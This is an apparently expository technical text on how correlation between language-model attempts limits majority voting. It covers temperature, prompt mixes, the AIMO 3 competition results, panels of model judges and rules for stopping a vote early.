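Attempts by one model can become less correlated without becoming less accurate, but only if the change helps on questions where the model used to fail. The usual ways to vary attempts are raising the temperature and giving some attempts a different prompt. Either one changes both the per-attempt accuracy p and the correlation ρ, and a fall in p can lower the majority vote's accuracy more than the fall in ρ raises it.

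### What a lower correlation is worth

The normal approximation gives a rough exchange rate between the two. It predicts the accuracy of a majority vote from the value of

$$\frac{p-\tfrac12}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\cdot\sqrt{N_{\mathrm{eff}}}$$

so two settings with the same value should vote equally well. With eight attempts, p = 0.69 and ρ = 0.30, N_eff is 8/(1 + 7 × 0.30) = 2.58. The expression is then (0.19/0.462) × 1.606 = 0.660, which corresponds to an accuracy of 74.5%. Suppose a new prompt or temperature lowers p to 0.67. The table shows how far ρ has to fall to make up for it.

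| p | ρ | N_eff | Value of the expression | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.30 | 2.58 | 0.660 | 74.5% |
| 0.67 | 0.30 | 2.58 | 0.581 | 71.9% |
| 0.67 | 0.25 | 2.91 | 0.617 | 73.1% |
| 0.67 | 0.20 | 3.33 | 0.660 | 74.5% |

Losing two points of per-attempt accuracy is worth it only if the correlation falls by more than a third. To find the break-even point for other values, write d for (p − ½)/√(p(1−p)), mark the values after the change with a prime, and set the two expressions equal:

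$$1+(N-1)\rho'=\left(\frac{d'}{d}\right)^{2}\,[\,1+(N-1)\rho\,]$$

From the same starting point, if p falls to 0.65, ρ must fall to 0.12 to make up for it. If p falls below about 0.61, even independent attempts would not make up for the loss. With fewer attempts, ρ has to fall further. When p falls from 0.69 to 0.67, ρ must reach 0.12 with three attempts but only 0.23 with 64, because correlation causes more of the variation in a large vote than in a small one.

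This rate doesn't hold in every exact model. Under the beta-binomial, the exchange in the table also breaks even, with vote accuracy at 73.9% before and after. Under common shock, accuracy falls from 80.9% to 79.9%, and ρ would have to fall to 0.14 to break even. The rate is only a rule of thumb because p and ρ alone don't determine how accurate a vote is. Whether the exchange helps depends on how q, the success probability, changes on each question.

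### Raising the temperature

The effect of temperature is easiest to see when a model answers yes or no with a single token. If its success probability on a question is q at temperature 1, then at temperature T it is

$$q_T=\frac{q^{1/T}}{q^{1/T}+(1-q)^{1/T}}$$

A question with q = 0.7 at temperature 1 has q = 0.60 at temperature 2 and 0.84 at temperature 0.5. For a question with q = 0.3, the values are 0.40 and 0.16. Raising the temperature moves q toward one half but never past it, so the most likely answer stays the same. A very large vote at any temperature therefore gives the same answer as a single greedy attempt. In this simple case, adding votes at a high temperature only brings the accuracy closer to that of greedy decoding, which takes far less compute.

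Liu's yes-or-no experiments come close to this case because the models answered without reasoning first. Each cell below gives the values at temperatures 0.2, 1.0 and 2.0. The five-vote figures are the per-attempt accuracy plus Liu's measured gain. They are approximate because Liu estimated accuracy from two attempts per question and the gain from five.

| Model and task | Correlation ρ | One attempt | Five votes |
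|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, QNLI | 0.88, 0.56, 0.42 | 80.7%, 78.1%, 75.5% | 80.8%, 80.1%, 78.0% |
| Phi-4-mini, QNLI | 0.87, 0.64, 0.52 | 83.0%, 81.5%, 80.2% | 83.0%, 82.7%, 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QNLI | 0.98, 0.91, 0.87 | 84.2%, 84.1%, 83.9% | 84.1%, 84.2%, 84.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, QQP | 0.87, 0.43, 0.23 | 65.3%, 62.2%, 60.2% | 65.3%, 64.1%, 62.7% |
| Phi-4-mini, QQP | 0.95, 0.78, 0.70 | 70.6%, 70.6%, 71.0% | 70.5%, 70.6%, 71.3% |
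| Qwen2.5-7B, QQP | 0.97, 0.88, 0.86 | 81.2%, 81.2%, 80.9% | 81.2%, 81.2%, 81.0% |

Every rise in temperature lowered the correlation, but in five of the six rows, majority voting over five answers was less accurate at temperature 2.0 than at 0.2. The two largest falls in correlation, both for Llama, came with the two largest losses in accuracy, about 2.6 points on QQP and nearly 3 on QNLI. The exception is Phi on QQP, where five-vote accuracy rose by about 0.7 points. But Phi's per-attempt accuracy also rose slightly there, and the standard errors of the accuracies are about half a point.

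Temperature can do more when a model reasons before it answers, because it affects every token of the chain and can change which final answer is most common. A low temperature favors the likeliest lines of reasoning. If one very likely line leads to a wrong answer and many less likely ones lead to the right answer, greedy decoding would miss the right answer, while a vote over samples at a higher temperature may find it. PaLM-540B's large gain on GSM8K shows that a vote over sampled chains can be much more accurate than greedy decoding. But a high temperature also makes an error more likely at each step, and long chains have many steps.

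A high temperature also increases the number of attempts the vote needs. For a question with two possible answers and q = 0.7, about 36 attempts are enough to keep the vote's error below 5%, by the margin formula. At temperature 2, q falls to 0.60 and the number rises to about 136.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* that high temperatures need a prohibitive number of samples before the vote stabilizes, while low temperatures can amplify the model's biases. Their method therefore adjusts the temperature according to the model's confidence. It lowers the temperature when the model is uncertain, so that attempts concentrate on the most likely answers, and raises it when the model is confident, to explore alternatives.

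On mathematical reasoning tasks with few samples, the method had higher average and best-case accuracy than voting with a fixed amount of variety, whichever temperature it started from. The gain came from controlling temperature rather than from increasing variety on every question. On the questions where the model is least sure, the method makes attempts less varied, which fits the arithmetic above. When two answers are nearly tied, the vote needs either more samples or a wider gap between them, and with few samples only a wider gap is possible. The risk is that a lower temperature also settles the vote faster when the leading answer is wrong.

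### When a mix of prompts works

In the one-token case, varying the prompt can help in a way that changing the temperature cannot, because one prompt may succeed on questions where another fails. Suppose a set of questions is split evenly between two kinds. Prompt A has q = 0.9 on the first kind and 0.3 on the second, and prompt B has the reverse. The table compares three ways of drawing eight attempts, with a coin toss to settle ties.

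| Prompts | Per-attempt accuracy | Eight votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for every attempt, or B for every attempt | 60% | 56.2% | 50% |
| A or B at random for each attempt | 60% | 71.0% | 100% |
| Four attempts with A and four with B | 60% | 75.0% | 100% |

With one prompt, ρ is 0.375 and the vote does worse than a single attempt. The model is right on almost all of the questions that suit the prompt but wrong on most of the others, so a large vote gets only half of the questions right. Choosing a prompt at random for each attempt works like fetching a separate document each time. Every question then has q = 0.6, ρ falls to zero while per-attempt accuracy stays the same, and a large enough vote gets every question right.

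An equal split does better than random choice because fixing how many attempts use each prompt makes the number of correct attempts vary less. An attempt with A and an attempt with B have a correlation of −0.375, since each prompt does well where the other does badly. The correlation can be negative only because the two prompts have different success probabilities on a given question.

For a random mix, the variation between questions follows from the two prompts' own variation and how closely they track each other:

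$$\mathrm{Var}(q_{\text{mix}})=\tfrac14\big[\mathrm{Var}(q_A)+\mathrm{Var}(q_B)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(q_A,q_B)\big]$$

If, on each question, the two prompts are equally likely to produce a correct answer, the covariance equals the variance of either one and mixing changes nothing. The lower the covariance, the more mixing evens out the differences in accuracy between questions. A developer can estimate the covariance by running each prompt once on the same labelled questions, then subtracting the product of the two accuracies from the share of questions that both attempts got right.

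Mixing does not help if B is weaker than A on every question. Lowering any attempt's chance of success lowers the chance of a correct majority, so replacing some of A's attempts with B's makes the vote less accurate on every question, however varied the attempts become. For example, let A have q = 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.6 on the rest, and let B have 0.8 and 0.5. Choosing between them at random for each attempt lowers ρ slightly, from 0.12 to 0.11, but the accuracy of eight votes falls from 85.4% to 79.8%.

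This conclusion depends on the strict majority rule. Under plurality, adding a weaker prompt can still help if it produces different wrong answers. Suppose a model using prompt A gives the correct answer with probability 0.4 and the wrong answer 12 with probability 0.5. Using prompt B, it gives the correct answer with probability 0.35 and the wrong answer 15 with probability 0.5. A large plurality vote using either prompt alone picks the wrong answer. An even mix of the two reduces the collision rate (how often two wrong attempts agree). The correct answer then has probability 0.375 and each of those wrong answers about 0.25, so the correct answer wins.

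Varying a prompt's wording can lower accuracy by more than voting recovers. In Liu's experiment with randomly worded QNLI questions, a majority vote over three Phi-4-mini attempts was about three points less accurate than a single attempt with the direct wording, even though an average of nine in sixteen calls used that wording. A single attempt with a random wording was right 76.5% of the time. A majority vote over three independent attempts at that accuracy would have been right 86.0% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the direct wording, so lower correlation could in principle have made up the loss. But under the beta-binomial model, the correlation ρ would have had to be about 0.07 to match the direct wording, and Liu measured 0.25.

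### The AIMO 3 experiments

Nitarach tested mixed prompts in the third Progress Prize of the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO 3), a Kaggle competition. Each entry had five hours on one H100 GPU to solve 50 problems of up to International Mathematical Olympiad level. Every answer was a whole number from 0 to 99,999.

Nitarach's system had gpt-oss-120b make eight parallel attempts at each problem, with the same prompt, a temperature of 1.0 and different random seeds. Each attempt could write and run Python code. The system divided the remaining time equally among the remaining problems and stopped early on a problem if four of the eight attempts agreed on an answer greater than 1. The vote gave more weight to attempts in which the model was more confident of its tokens.

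Each alternative prompt told the model to follow a particular strategy: try small cases first, work backwards from the constraints, or classify the problem and then apply standard techniques. Later experiments added a prompt that began with code and another that began with equations. The table lists each mix as the number of attempts with the original prompt, followed by the numbers with small cases, working backwards and classifying.

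| Setting | Score out of 50 |
|---|---|
| **gpt-oss-120b, 8 attempts** | |
| Baseline: original prompt, temperature 1.0 | mean 39.3, standard deviation 1.7, over 21 runs |
| Prompt mix 5+1+1+1 | 40 |
| Prompt mix 3+2+2+1 | 40 |
| Prompt mix 2+2+2+2 | 38 |
| Small cases only | 37 |
| Working backwards only | 39 |
| Classifying only | 36 |
| Code first only | 41, 38, 34 |
| Equations first only | 39 |
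| Temperature 0.5 | 38 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 40 |
| Temperature 1.2, with a stricter cutoff on unlikely tokens | 37 |
| Prompt mix 2+2+2+2 at temperature 0.5 | 36 |
| **gpt-oss-20b** | |
| 3 attempts | mean 28.3 (26, 28, 31) |
| 8 attempts | mean 31.0 (35, 28, 30) |
| 32 attempts | 26 |

Nitarach concludes that every change to the prompt failed because sampling at temperature 1.0 already makes the attempts different enough, and the alternative prompts lower accuracy by more than they lower correlation.

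The scores cannot support a conclusion that strong. Nitarach ran each variant of gpt-oss-120b only once, except for code first. Most of the scores are within about one and a half standard deviations of the baseline mean, and all of them are within the baseline's range of 34 to 42. Chance can also change a score by several points between runs of the same configuration. Code first scored 41, the best result of any variant, and then 38 and 34.

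Nitarach also describes a steady decline as prompts become more diverse, but the scores go from 39.3 for the baseline to 40, 40 and 38. The three mixes average 39.3, the same as the baseline. With three mixed runs, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points, so mixing could plausibly have raised or lowered the score by two points. It would take about 50 runs of each setting to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point, and Nitarach had 42 submissions in all.

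Nitarach appears to have counted the three prompt mixes as baseline runs. The list of baseline scores has 21 entries, but the submission log has only 18 baseline runs, and the three extra scores (40, 40 and 38) are exactly those of the mixes. Without them, the mean is still 39.3 and the standard deviation rises to 1.8, so none of the comparisons changes much.

There is better evidence that the alternative prompts were weaker when used alone. Their seven runs average 37.7, which is 1.6 points, or about two standard errors, below the baseline. But a score after voting mixes the effects of p and ρ, and Nitarach measured neither. The estimate of ρ comes from the formula that gives the same negative number whatever the data. The paper's p of 0.69 is the value that would give a score of 39.3 on 50 equally hard problems if the eight attempts at each were independent and at least five had to be correct.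 If ρ were 0.30, the normal approximation would put p at about 0.72. Weaker prompts may lose more from lower accuracy than they gain from lower correlation, but these experiments don't test that explanation.

The same problem affects the experiment that Nitarach calls the critical test, which mixed prompts at temperature 0.5. A low temperature should leave the most room for prompts to add variety. The mix scored 36 and the single prompt scored 38 in one run each, but two runs with identical settings would differ by that much about four times in ten. The claim that a temperature of 1.0 is best is no better supported, since 0.8 scored slightly higher.

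The difference between models is much clearer. With the same eight attempts, system and stopping rule, gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0, which is 8.3 points, or about four standard errors, below gpt-oss-120b. Only one of its three runs scored above the larger model's worst run. Using the better model raised the score far more than any change to the prompts or temperature that Nitarach tried. Some prompt changes could still add a point or two, since the experiments were too small to detect gains of that size.

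More attempts did not make up for the weaker model either. With 32 attempts, gpt-oss-20b scored 26, below both of its averages for smaller votes. Nitarach attributes this to the 32 attempts sharing the same five hours, which left each less time to finish. The run was not repeated, and it tests the trade-off between the number of attempts and the time for each as much as it tests the effect of correlation.

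*Solving International Mathematical Olympiad with GPT-OSS-120B (AIMO3)*, by another competitor, credits variety among attempts for solving all ten problems in a small test set. Its system ran nine attempts, using three different prompts and temperatures of 0.2 or 0.6. The system also changed the stopping rule and the vote weighting, and the paper doesn't test the effect of the prompts separately. Nitarach's baseline, with one prompt, also solved all ten of its local test problems.

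### The gap between finding an answer and choosing it

Much of the room for improvement in AIMO 3 lay elsewhere. The competition's hosts estimated that gpt-oss-120b would find the correct answer at least once in 20 attempts on about 45.5 of the 50 problems (95% interval: 43 to 48), and at least once in 100 attempts on about 49. Nitarach puts the gap between this pass@20 figure and the best voting score, 42, at six points, but it is 3.5. The six may come from the baseline mean, which is 6.2 points below the pass@20 figure. The mean is the fairer comparison, because 42 is the luckiest of many runs.

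Nitarach attributes the whole gap to selection, with the correct answer present among the eight attempts but outvoted. Some of the gap must come from the system making eight attempts instead of 20. On a problem with q = 0.1, the correct answer turns up at least once in 20 attempts 88% of the time, but in eight attempts only 57% of the time. The hosts' figure also applies to the private problems, whereas the daily scores in a Kaggle competition normally come from a separate public set.

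The final results fit the view that choosing answers was the harder part. In the talk *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify*, Nakago (2026), a Sakana AI engineer whose team competed, reports that nobody reached 47 out of 50, the score required for the $1.5 million overall prize. According to Nakago, twenty attempts by an open model could contain enough correct answers to reach that score, but majority voting could not pick them out.

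The final ranking differed sharply from the earlier one, and high-variance entries did best. Nakago traces much of the variance to time management, because the problems arrived one at a time in random order and a system had to decide how long to spend on each without knowing what would come next. Nitarach built the baseline on the same public notebook that Nakago cites as an example of high variance. Nakago estimates that if 200 entrants submitted such a system, about four would reach 45 by luck, and an entry with a better average but less variance would have almost no chance of winning. Rankings in this competition are therefore weak evidence about which way of drawing attempts is more accurate.

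## Does voting across different models avoid the problem?

Voting across different models lowers the correlation between votes but leaves much of it. In most published comparisons, a mixed panel is more accurate than its average member but no more accurate than its best one. Correlated errors are part of the reason, but the models also differ in accuracy, so several weaker ones can outvote a stronger one.

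### Voters with different strengths

Suppose models A and B each make one fresh attempt at the same question. Their success probabilities, q_A and q_B, can differ. Over a set of questions, the covariance of their scores is the covariance of q_A and q_B, where two attempts by one model would have the variance of a single q. The correlation between the two models is therefore

$$\rho_{AB}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q_A,q_B)}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}}\le\sqrt{\rho_A\,\rho_B}$$

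Here ρ_A is the correlation between repeated attempts by model A, and ρ_B is the same for model B. The inequality holds because a covariance never exceeds the product of the two standard deviations. If ρ_A and ρ_B are both 0.5, the correlation between the two models is at most 0.5, and it is lower if they tend to fail on different questions.

The cost is that some of the votes now come from weaker models. Suppose three models err independently and are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. A majority vote is right only 79.2% of the time. The two weaker models overrule the strong one on 14.4% of questions where it is right, and on only 3.6% where it is wrong. If the strong model has accuracy a and each of the others has accuracy b, the vote beats the strong model only when

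$$\left(\frac{b}{1-b}\right)^{2}>\frac{a}{1-a}$$

For a = 0.9, b must be above 0.75. Correlation between the weaker models' errors makes the vote less accurate. If that correlation is 0.4, and their errors are uncorrelated with the strong model's, the vote's accuracy falls to 71.5%. *RAL2M* (2026), a paper on combining yes-or-no judgments from several models, warns that weaker but highly correlated models can outvote a strong one.

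### Nine judges worth about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between nine models from seven developers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Kohli calls them judges because developers often use panels of models to grade other models' work.

The main tests used 1,000 items from each of three language-inference sets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. One hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label counted as correct. In a fourth test, on 1,000 items from RewardBench, the judge picked the better of two responses to a prompt. Each judge voted once per item at temperature zero.

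| Test set | Mean error correlation | N_eff | Panel | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the judges' individual accuracies ranged from 64.4% to 71.8% and averaged 67.5%. The panel beat that average by 4.5 points but was about level with the best judge, Qwen3-32B. Its 0.2-point lead over Qwen3-32B amounts to two items, fewer than the 11 items on which a program broke tied votes arbitrarily. On the other three datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

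Nine judges did better than nine greedy answers from one model, which would be nearly identical and count as about one vote. But with a correlation of 0.391, no number of judges could count as more than 2.6 independent votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes from 32 judges on samples from the same three inference sets.

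Choosing models from different developers helped little. Pairs from the same developer had correlations of about 0.44, against an average of 0.39 for other pairs. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, N_eff fell to 1.93. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature to 0.5 left N_eff between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

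### The 22-point shortfall

To predict how independent judges would have voted, Kohli estimated how often each judge gave each label when a particular label was correct. Kohli made separate estimates for items with low, medium and high disagreement among the human annotators. A simulation then drew each judge's vote independently from those frequencies, 10,000 times per item. On MNLI, the simulated panel was correct about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points above the real panel.

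The 94% figure depends on the plurality rule. With nine independent judges who are each right 67.5% of the time, the correct label would win a strict majority on 86.8% of items. If each wrong vote were equally likely to go to either of the other two labels, the correct label would win under the plurality rule on 94.5%.

The normal approximation accounts for most of the shortfall. With p = 0.675 and 2.18 effective votes,

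$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.175\times\sqrt{2.18}}{\sqrt{0.675\times0.325}}\right)=\Phi(0.55)\approx 0.71$$

which is close to the observed 72.0%. The beta-binomial model also gives 71%, and it matches the votes in more detail. It predicts that all nine judges would be right on 28.8% of items and all nine wrong on 4.7%. The observed shares were 29.0% and 5.1%. Independent judges would all be right on only 2.9% of items and almost never all wrong.

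Kohli concludes that shared difficulty explains only 6.8% of the shortfall, but measures an item's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it. Human disagreement is a weak guide to what is hard for models, since the spread of the judges' votes had a correlation of only 0.30 with the spread of the human labels. The beta-binomial model assumes that items differ in how hard they are for all nine judges, and that the judges are independent given the item. It reproduces the panel's accuracy and the number of unanimous items, so the data don't require any further dependence between the judges.

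Some of the shared errors may also be reasonable readings of the items. Of the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of items that annotators disagreed on most, and on average 35% of annotators had chosen the panel's answer. But reasonable readings can't explain the whole correlation, because it was even higher on RewardBench, where the correct choice doesn't depend on a vote among annotators.

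More judges of the same kind would add almost nothing. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, give the lowest possible error for an unlimited number of equally accurate, equally correlated models on yes-or-no questions:

$$\text{lowest error}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{r}}\right)$$

Here α is each model's accuracy and r is the correlation between the hidden, normally distributed variables that determine which models err. This correlation is higher than the correlation between the errors themselves. At α = 0.675, an error correlation of 0.39 corresponds to an r of about 0.59. The formula then gives an error of about 28%, so unlimited judges would be right about 72% of the time, a level that nine judges had already reached.

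### Why weighting the votes recovered so little

If the judges differ in accuracy, the more accurate ones should perhaps get more weight. Kohli tried three methods. The first weighted each judge by its accuracy on items other than the ones being scored. The second, a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the judges, without an answer key. The third used the measured correlations to give less weight to judges whose errors duplicated those of others.

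| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy weights | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Correlation weights | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best judge alone | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

Kohli reports that weighting recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. This figure comes from AlphaNLI, where Dawid–Skene weighting gained 0.8 of the missing 7.6 points. Correlation weights recovered 21% of the shortfall on RewardBench but lost 2.5 points on AlphaNLI, and Kohli excludes them as unstable.

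Weighting votes by accuracy could hardly have changed the result. On MNLI the weights lie between about 0.644 and 0.718, so any five judges (at least 3.22 in total) outweigh the other four (at most 2.87). Four votes likewise always outweigh three. The weights can therefore only break ties, and they gained two items on MNLI. AlphaNLI and RewardBench have only two possible answers, so nine judges cannot tie and the weighted scores are identical to those of the plain vote.

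Probability theory gives better weights for independent judges. Suppose a question has L possible answers, and a judge with accuracy p spreads its errors evenly over the wrong ones. A vote from that judge multiplies the odds of its answer against any other by (L−1)p/(1−p). Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the best weight is

$$w=\ln\frac{(L-1)\,p}{1-p}$$

In the example with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% on a yes-or-no question, the weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The strong model then always decides the vote, which is right 90% of the time. On MNLI, though, the judges are too similar in accuracy for such weights to matter. The weights would run only from 1.29 to 1.63, and the five weakest judges would still outweigh the four strongest.

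Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation goes further than the evidence. Following the best judge is itself a weighting scheme, with all the weight on one voter, and it recovered 46% of the shortfall on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Kohli picked the best judge using the same items that measured its accuracy, which slightly inflates that accuracy, but a lead of 6.5 points over 1,000 items is far too large to be luck. The schemes that failed kept a large share of the weight on every judge.

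### Different models, same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes in a much larger collection. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they calculated how often the two gave the same answer when both were wrong, which is the two-model counterpart of the collision rate for one model.

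| Leaderboard | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 60% | 33.3% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. On Helm, when two models were each one standard deviation above average accuracy, they gave the same wrong answer on about 13 more of every 100 questions they both missed than an average pair did. Choosing the most accurate models for a panel therefore tends to select models that make the same mistakes.

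Some of this agreement may not come from similarities between the models. If a question has one tempting wrong option, unrelated models will be drawn to it too. Accurate models also make few mistakes, so questions with a faulty answer key, where both models gave the correct answer, could make up a larger share of their "shared errors".

Shared errors limited the gain from voting across models on a benchmark of Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions, at temperature zero and without internet access. Single models answered between 57.7% (Command R) and 90.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the questions correctly, with an average of 74.6%. The vote was right on 84.3%, about 10 points above the average, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 each did better alone. When models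 failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

If the 15 models had made independent errors, the vote would have been right more than 98% of the time and would have beaten even Gemini. Correlated errors removed most of that gain. Because all votes counted equally, the eleven weaker models pulled the vote's accuracy below that of the four strongest.

Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group "knows" the answer but no rule can extract it without an answer key. The figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions. The study tested only a plain vote, so other rules might recover more correct answers.

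Three different models can behave almost exactly like one. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily advice on US stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, each asked separately. When all three gave advice on the same stock, they unanimously recommended buying it more than 95% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% if their errors had been independent.

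Mixing different models usually raises the limit on a team's effective size. Bertalanič and Fortuna compared teams of Qwen2.5-7B with teams made up equally of Qwen, Llama and Ministral models. In both, the models saw one another's answers and revised their own. They measured effective size by the variety of the answers. With mixing, the limit for ever-larger teams rose from about 1.2 to 1.9 on hard multiple-choice questions, from 1.8 to 2.9 on word problems and from 1.2 to 1.8 on GPQA-Diamond. All the mixed-team limits were below three, the number of different models in the team.

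### When a mixed panel is worth having

The case for mixed panels goes back to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 voted on whether answers to factual questions were correct, and the paper compared the verdicts with those of human graders. The scores below are Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect.

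| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best panel member alone | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets, at less than a seventh of the cost. It also beat its best single member on two of the three, though only by 0.014 and 0.004. Kohli suggests that panels looked good in this study because it compared them with the average judge, but its tables list every member separately. GPT-4 was also easy to beat on Natural Questions, where a prompt telling it not to overthink raised its score to 0.725. The three members were close in accuracy, which is when weaker voters hurt a vote least.

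When the members differ more in accuracy, the best model can clearly beat the panel's vote, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did on Colombian law. Choosing members whose errors overlap less can still improve a panel. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose such members without an answer key, using 38 models and ten benchmarks.

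Tieman and Markou measured how much models differ in the structure of their responses by compressing pairs of responses to open-ended prompts. Two responses with similar structure shrink more when compressed together than when compressed separately. A control with shuffled text removes the effects of length and character frequency. Model pairs that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the relationship was modest. Tieman and Markou then formed panels of five models that gave an answer only when at least three members agreed on it. Panels chosen for high diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than random panels of similar ability, and slightly more correct ones. Differences in the meaning of the responses did not predict fewer shared errors once structural difference was held fixed.

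With an answer key, the panel can be chosen more directly. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if errors are independent, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models, so only correlation can justify including a weaker one. Their method adds models one at a time, each time choosing the one that provides the most new information about the correct answer. On two question-answering sets and a set of film reviews, the panels it chose did better than panels of the most accurate models.

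Li and colleagues found the same pattern among their 32 judges. They scored every possible panel of five and of seven on the three inference sets and on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. In all eight cases, some other panel was more accurate than the panel of the most accurate judges. Replacing at most two members raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2.7 points, depending on the selection rule. Replacements chosen for diversity ranked between 15th and 32nd individually, while the judges they replaced ranked in the top six. The gains are somewhat too high because Li and colleagues selected and scored the panels on the same items.

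A plain vote needs no answer key. *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) gives this as a reason for combining three models by majority when judging whether a product matches a shopper's search. Two of its models disagreed on 14.2% of the test examples. The third model could affect the outcome only on those examples, because the other two already form a majority when they agree.

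Without labelled questions, a developer also can't tell which model is best, and the best model changes from task to task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was Kohli's best judge on SNLI and RewardBench but came third on MNLI. On MNLI, a judge picked at random would be right 67.5% of the time on average, while the panel was right 72.0% of the time. On Colombian law, the figures are 74.6% for a random pick and 84.3% for the panel.

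Even a small labelled sample can change the choice between using one model and taking a vote. With 100 labelled questions, a measured accuracy near 87% has a standard error of about 3.4 points. That is too imprecise to rank the four strongest models on Colombian law, whose accuracies lie within 5 points of one another, but each of the four was more accurate than the vote of all 15 models.

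## How many attempts are worth paying for?

Only a few attempts are worth paying for on most questions. A vote usually settles quickly on the model's most common answer, and further attempts confirm that answer whether it is right or wrong. A program can therefore avoid most of the computation of a large vote by stopping once one answer has a clear lead. If the most common answer is wrong, correcting it takes a different approach from adding votes, such as a longer attempt or a way to check the answers.

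### What a lead in the votes shows

Take a yes-or-no question where either answer is equally likely to be correct beforehand, and suppose every attempt is right with the same known probability p, independently of the others. If the votes split k to N−k, the leading answer is either correct, in which case those votes had probability p^k(1−p)^(N−k), or wrong, in which case they had probability p^(N−k)(1−p)^k. Dividing the first by the sum of the two cancels everything except the lead, d = k − (N−k):

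$$\Pr(\text{leading answer is correct})=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{d}}$$

At p = 0.7, a majority with a two-vote lead is right with probability 0.845. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) works through the case of 14 votes that split 8–6. Before the votes are counted, the majority of 14 is right with probability 0.938, so a narrow split is a good reason to be less confident, but it doesn't mean that voting has failed. With 20 independent attempts at p = 0.9, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two attempts disagree with it about 61% of the time.

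The formula treats 2–0 and 8–6 as equally strong evidence because it assumes that every question is equally hard. The borderline model (q = 0.95 on half of the questions and 0.45 on the rest) and the clear-cut model (0.825 on 80% and 0.2 on the rest) also have p = 0.7, but their q varies between questions. For these models, a leading answer with k of N votes is correct with probability A/(A + B), where A is the average of q^k(1−q)^(N−k) over the questions and B is the average of q^(N−k)(1−q)^k.

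| Votes | Formula with p = 0.7 | Borderline model | Clear-cut model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–0 | 84.5% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 8–6 | 84.5% | 40.1% | 68.1% |
| 5–0 | 98.6% | 94.0% | 82.3% |
| 14–0 | over 99.99% | 99.95% | 86.0% |

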